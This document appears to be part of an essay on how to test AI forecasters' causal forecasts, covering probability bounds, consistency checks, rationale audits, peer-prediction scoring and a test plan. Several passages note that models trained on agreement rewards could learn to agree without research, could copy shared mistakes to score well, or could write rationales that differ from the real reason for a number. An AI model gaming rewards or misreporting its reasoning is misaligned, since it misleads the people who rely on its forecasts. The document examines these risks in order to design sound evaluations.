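### Limits set by the ordinary forecasts

A forecaster's ordinary forecasts restrict what its causal forecast can be. The figures that Claude Opus 5 gave FutureSearch imply that 150 of 10,000 possible futures contain a pause, and that 93 of those 150 contain a billion-dollar disaster. Imposing a pause changes nothing in the 150 futures that have one anyway. In the other 9,850, it might be followed by a disaster every time or never. So the number of futures with a disaster would be between 93 and 93 + 9,850 = 9,943, and the causal forecast for a pause has to be between 0.9% and 99.4%. In general,

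P(A and B) ≤ P(B|do(A)) ≤ P(A and B) + P(not A).

The same reasoning gives much tighter limits for the option of no pause. A disaster occurs in 788 of the 9,850 futures without a pause, and preventing the pause in the other 150 could add between 0 and 150 more. The causal forecast for no pause must therefore be between 7.9% and 9.4%. A model that gave 15% would contradict its own ordinary forecasts.

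So the check is strict for an intervention that will almost certainly happen anyway, but it rules out very little for an unlikely one, which is the kind people usually want to know about. It also can't detect when a forecaster has given a conditional forecast instead of a causal one. The conditional forecast always lies within the limits, because it assumes that imposing the pause in the other futures would lead to a disaster just as often as in the 150. In the invented election, the limits for Ocasio-Cortez are 35% and 93%, so the correct 60% and the misleading 83% both pass.

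The check is no better at judging the effect of a choice, which is the difference between the two causal forecasts. For the pause, that difference could be anything from a reduction of 8.5 percentage points to an increase of 91.6. Whatever the forecasts, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so arithmetic alone can never show that a choice matters.

An extra assumption can help a lot. Suppose the senator is sure that a pause would never cause a disaster. Then if a pause were imposed everywhere, disasters would happen in at most the 93 + 788 = 881 futures that already contain one, so the causal forecast can't be above 8.8%, and she can reject a forecast of 62%. Her assumption might be wrong, though, for example if a pause moved training to less careful companies abroad.

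### Do the answers fit together?

Other checks compare forecasts with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules that related probabilities should obey. One is that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Another, the multiplication rule, is that P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(A and B). They asked models each question separately and measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers (a Dutch book). A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving the two parties in a presidential election 50% and 60% chances of winning.

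Forecasts from OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, violated the multiplication rule in 41% of tests based on questions from forecasting platforms and 66% of those based on news articles.

These tests need no outcomes, so they can compare forecasters on questions that won't resolve for years. How well the results track accuracy depends on the rule being tested. Models that did better on the multiplication rule also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate.

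Across all ten rules, the correlations on the betting measure were 0.62 and 0.49. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general exam for language models, predicted its Brier score almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting, which Paleka and colleagues partly accept.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link in newer models. Their rankings of 15 models by consistency and by accuracy on share prices had a correlation of 0.91. But they point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that a full test of a set of probabilities checks everything that the laws of probability require of them. If the answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they're irrational, but the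 beliefs behind them could still be terrible.

Making forecasts more consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to obey a rule, and it became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a small model to read the rationales for a group of related forecasts and revise the numbers. This improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% and reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. They also tried a language model without this training, which removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

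#### Rules for causal answers

Some of these rules would penalise a correct causal forecast. In the invented election, the party has a 42% chance of nominating Ocasio-Cortez and a 34.8% chance of both nominating her and winning with her. The conditional forecast that she wins, 83%, passes the multiplication rule because 0.42 × 83% is about 34.8%, but the correct causal forecast, 60%, fails because 0.42 × 60% is 25.2%.

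We can use this as a test. If a forecaster believes that her nomination would signal a crisis, and its supposedly causal forecast still satisfies the multiplication rule, it has probably answered the conditional question rather than the causal one.

Other rules apply unchanged when the forecasts are all about the same option. With a pause, the chances of a disaster and of no disaster must still add up to 100%, and a disaster costing over $10 billion can't be more likely than one costing over $1 billion. A forecaster could follow all these rules while always answering the conditional question instead of the causal one, because the rules also hold for conditional probabilities.

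The most useful rule is that the direct answer should match the one calculated by controlling for the confounder. If the forecaster's separate answers about the economy imply 60% for Ocasio-Cortez but its direct answer was 83%, the answers contradict each other. The two could also agree and both be wrong, because a confounder that nobody thought of would be missing from the calculation and perhaps from the direct answer too.

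#### Separate conversations or one?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a test of whether models update their beliefs correctly, asks related questions both within one chat and in separate chats, and treats consistency within one chat as the weaker requirement. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 possible events for a share at once, nearly all of its inconsistency disappeared.

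This may also explain a more optimistic finding in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents a forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena. The paper reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. A model that sees such questions side by side can adjust its probabilities to be consistent with each other.

A user who wants advice should therefore ask about all the options together, as FutureSearch recommends. Someone testing the forecaster should ask about each option separately, because a model that has already given one probability can adjust the next to be consistent with it without working out how the two are related.

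A forecast of a whole series of numbers can be checked for another kind of consistency. In *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forecast quantities such as traffic under conditions that may never occur. They have no real traffic to compare these forecasts with, so they score how well each one fits the road's past pattern and the condition described. This would catch a forecast that ignores a World Cup final or predicts motorway levels of traffic on a quiet road. But a forecast can look plausible on both counts and still get the size of the effect wrong.

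### Reading the rationale

Sometimes the mistake is visible in the rationale. Opus 5 explained its 62% by imagining that "something snapped the political system" before Congress passed the pause. A causal forecast has to exclude this kind of backtracking.

An auditor can look for phrases like "for this to pass" or "the fact that they chose this suggests". The auditor can also list, separately for each option, everything the rationale assumes about the world before the decision. The two lists should be identical. If only the list for a pause includes an AI attack, the forecast is comparing options that start from different pasts.

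A forecaster can mention a shock in the rationale as long as the shock doesn't affect the probability. To check this, the auditor can delete the probability, give the rationale to another person or model, and ask what probability it supports. If the rationale describes a pause that slightly reduces the risk but the forecast is 62%, something other than the stated reasoning produced that number.

FutureSearch relies on this kind of reading when it says that its causal instructions work. But a model may settle on a number for one reason and write down a different reason. The result from Yuan and colleagues gives only limited reassurance. Their method improved the Brier score by 9.3% with the rationales and 2.7% without them, so the rationales contained useful information that the numbers didn't. This doesn't show that the rationales described how the model reached its numbers, because a list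 of relevant facts would also help.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) does this for language models in general, and separately changes the instructions to measure their influence on the answer. For a causal forecast, one could remove the sentences about a shock from the rationale and have the model continue from the edited text. If the forecast stays at 62%, those sentences did not produce it. If it falls, they had some influence, though there may be other influences that the model never wrote down.

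Backward reasoning in a rationale is good evidence that the forecast isn't causal, but a rationale with no apparent mistakes is only weak evidence that the forecast is causal.

### Paying forecasters to agree

Economists have designed ways to reward honest answers when nobody will learn the truth. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's.

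Suppose two forecasters separately study whether a grant would help a project, and each finds either favourable or unfavourable evidence. The organiser knows that when one finds favourable evidence, the other does too 70% of the time, and that when one finds unfavourable evidence, the other finds favourable evidence 40% of the time. The organiser therefore converts each forecaster's report into a probability that the other will report "favourable", using 70% for a report of "favourable" and 40% for "unfavourable". The organiser then gives this forecast a Brier score against what the other forecaster reports.

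Lower scores are better. A forecaster who has favourable evidence and expects the other forecaster to be honest has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for telling the truth and 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30 for reporting "unfavourable". With unfavourable evidence, the expected score is 0.24 for honesty and 0.33 for lying. Each forecaster therefore does best by being honest if the other is, and the scores can be calculated without finding out whether the grant helped.

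However, they would score even better if both reported "favourable" every time. Each would then have a 70% forecast of something certain to happen, which scores 0.3² = 0.09. The rule rewards them for agreeing, whether or not they have studied the evidence.

Later schemes ask for probabilities directly. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues score forecasters by how close they come to the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen have people give forecasts one after another. The market may end at random after each forecast, and the earlier forecasts are then scored against the final one as if it were the outcome.

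These rules fail if the forecasters share a mistake. Suppose everyone in the other group answers the conditional question instead of the causal one and puts Ocasio-Cortez's chance at 83%. A forecaster who makes the same mistake matches their median and has zero error, while one who gives the correct 60% has a squared error of 0.23², or about 0.05. A forecaster who understands the causal question and knows that the others don't would therefore get the best score by also answering 83%.

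Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, sometimes rewards a better-informed minority. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Respondents earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose we ask ten models whether a pause would raise or lower the chance of a disaster, and the correct answer is "lower". Seven answer the conditional question instead of the causal one, say "raise", and expect 95% of the models to agree with them. The other three say "lower" but expect 70% to say "raise", because they know the question is confusing. The geometric mean of the ten predictions for "lower", which is the average Prelec uses, is about 8.6%. In fact 30% gave that answer, so it scores log(0.30/0.086), or about 1.25. "Raise" was less common than predicted and scores −0.21. The method favors the correct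 answer here only because three models noticed the confusion. If all ten had missed it, the scores would not have revealed the error.

Nobody pays a language model for its answers, so with AI forecasters these rules would serve as training rewards or as measures of agreement. Training on these rewards could teach models to agree without doing any research. Using the rules as measures relies on the models making different mistakes, which is doubtful for many products because two companies may have built their forecasters on the same general model.

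Scott Alexander collected three forecasts about colds for Astral Codex Ten. They were close together, which is somewhat reassuring, especially because one forecaster was human. When AIs disagree, he suggests trusting whichever one wins the others' money on prediction markets. But winning on markets can't settle a causal disagreement, because markets reward conditional forecasts.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model forecasts a 62% chance of a disaster if there is a pause and another forecasts 9%, at least one of them is wrong or has answered a different question, and the user can read both rationales to find out which.

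### Grading part of the answer

A platform can still grade the forecast for whichever option someone chooses. FutureSearch's forecaster gave ControlAI a 70% chance of reaching its target with $1 million and 39% without it. If the group gets the money and succeeds, the 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09. A rival forecast of 70% with the money and 69% without it would get the same score, even though it implies that the money makes almost no difference. The score depends only on the forecast for the chosen option, so it doesn't test the predicted effect of the money.

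Over many grants, a platform could grade the "if funded" forecasts on the projects that get money and the "if refused" forecasts on the rest. If funded projects succeed more often than forecast, either the forecaster was too pessimistic or the funder picked projects it privately knew to be good. The funder can make the grades more informative by telling the forecaster everything it knows before asking. The less private information goes into the choice, the more of the gap between forecasts and results must be the forecaster's error.

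A funder can also grade some forecasts early. For ControlAI, the forecaster estimated how many signatures each donation would add. The funder could also ask it to forecast the number of signatures after six months under each option, and any new staff hired by then. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show within a year whether the money was working as the rationale described. Nobody would know, though, how many of the signatures ControlAI would have collected anyway.

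### Waiting for a study or a panel

When only some places adopt a policy, a later study can estimate its effect, as in the research on phone bans in schools. A platform could announce in advance that it will grade forecasts against a particular study's estimate. This would grade the predicted difference between the options, whereas partial grading covers only one of the two forecasts.

The forecaster's best strategy is then to predict the study's estimate, including any error. If it believes that a policy raises employment by 8 points and expects the study's method to exaggerate this by 3, it should say 11. The platform can also ask for the forecaster's own estimate of the effect, but it can grade only the prediction of the study's estimate. Many decisions will never have such a study, because no other country or organisation made a similar choice at a similar time.

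A panel of experts can judge almost any question. If the Democrats don't nominate Newsom, for example, five experts could estimate several years later how he would have done. To keep the cost down, the platform could pick one question in 20 by lottery and convene panels only for those. Unlike choosing a nominee at random, this lottery doesn't change anyone's decision.

The panel needs careful instructions because it will know things the forecaster couldn't. If the party nominated Ocasio-Cortez, the panel may know that there was a crisis and put Newsom's chance near 95%. Even if it knew only about the nomination, the correct answer to "what would have happened?" would be 89%. The forecast under review was correct at 68%, so the platform should ask the panel for Newsom's chance as of the day before the decision, ignoring everything that followed. People find it hard to ignore what they know,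 and the panel may also confuse the conditional question with the causal one. A forecaster that expects this confusion would score best by making the same mistake.

### A test plan

Suppose a research group wants to compare several AI forecasters on 100 real decisions that people will make in the coming year. The plan below is a proposal for how it could combine the checks.

1. **Begin with questions that have answers.** Use trial results with every mention of random assignment removed, and simulated worlds with a confounder of known strength. This is the only step that tests the size of predicted effects before the real decisions play out. Drop any forecaster that gives the confounded answer.
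2. **Ask each of the 100 questions in six versions, in separate conversations.** These are the conditional question, the causal question, the causal question with a secret coin toss, the causal question with each of two stories about what would lead to the choice, and the causal question with an irrelevant remark.
3. **Check the arithmetic.** Ask for the ordinary forecasts, the chance of each important confounder, and the outcome's chance in each combination. Reject causal forecasts outside the limits, and compare the rest with the ones that these answers imply.
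4. **Have someone read the rationales without seeing the numbers.** The reader marks every inference from the decision to its causes and estimates the probability that the rationale supports.
5. **Compare the forecasters that are left.** Prefer those built on different underlying models, include a few people, and investigate large disagreements. Don't reward agreement.
6. **Publish the forecasts before anyone decides.** Include early signs to watch for under each option, and name the study or the date of the panel that will provide a later grade.

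The second step measures how much confounding is left. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster with a pause at 62% in the conditional version, 30% in the causal version and 10% with the coin. The causal instruction should have lowered its answer by 52 points but lowered it by only 32, so 20/52, or 38%, of the confounding remains. For all 100 questions, the group should divide the total points remaining by the total that should have been removed, counting each question in the direction of its own confounding. Calculating a separate percentage for each question would give extreme values for questions with almost no confounding.

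This comparison needs far fewer questions than Brier scores do, because it doesn't depend on how events happen to turn out. Suppose irrelevant remarks shift a model's answers with a standard deviation of five points. Over 100 questions, the average shift has a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 points, so a consistent two-point shift towards the conditional answers would be easy to see. Using Brier scores to distinguish two forecasters eight points apart took about 540 graded questions.

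At $8 a forecast, the six versions would cost about $4,800 for each forecaster. A senator with one question could ask for only the causal version, the coin version and the irrelevant-remark version, for $24. If the coin changes the answer much more than the remark does, she should use the coin version and read its rationale before she votes.
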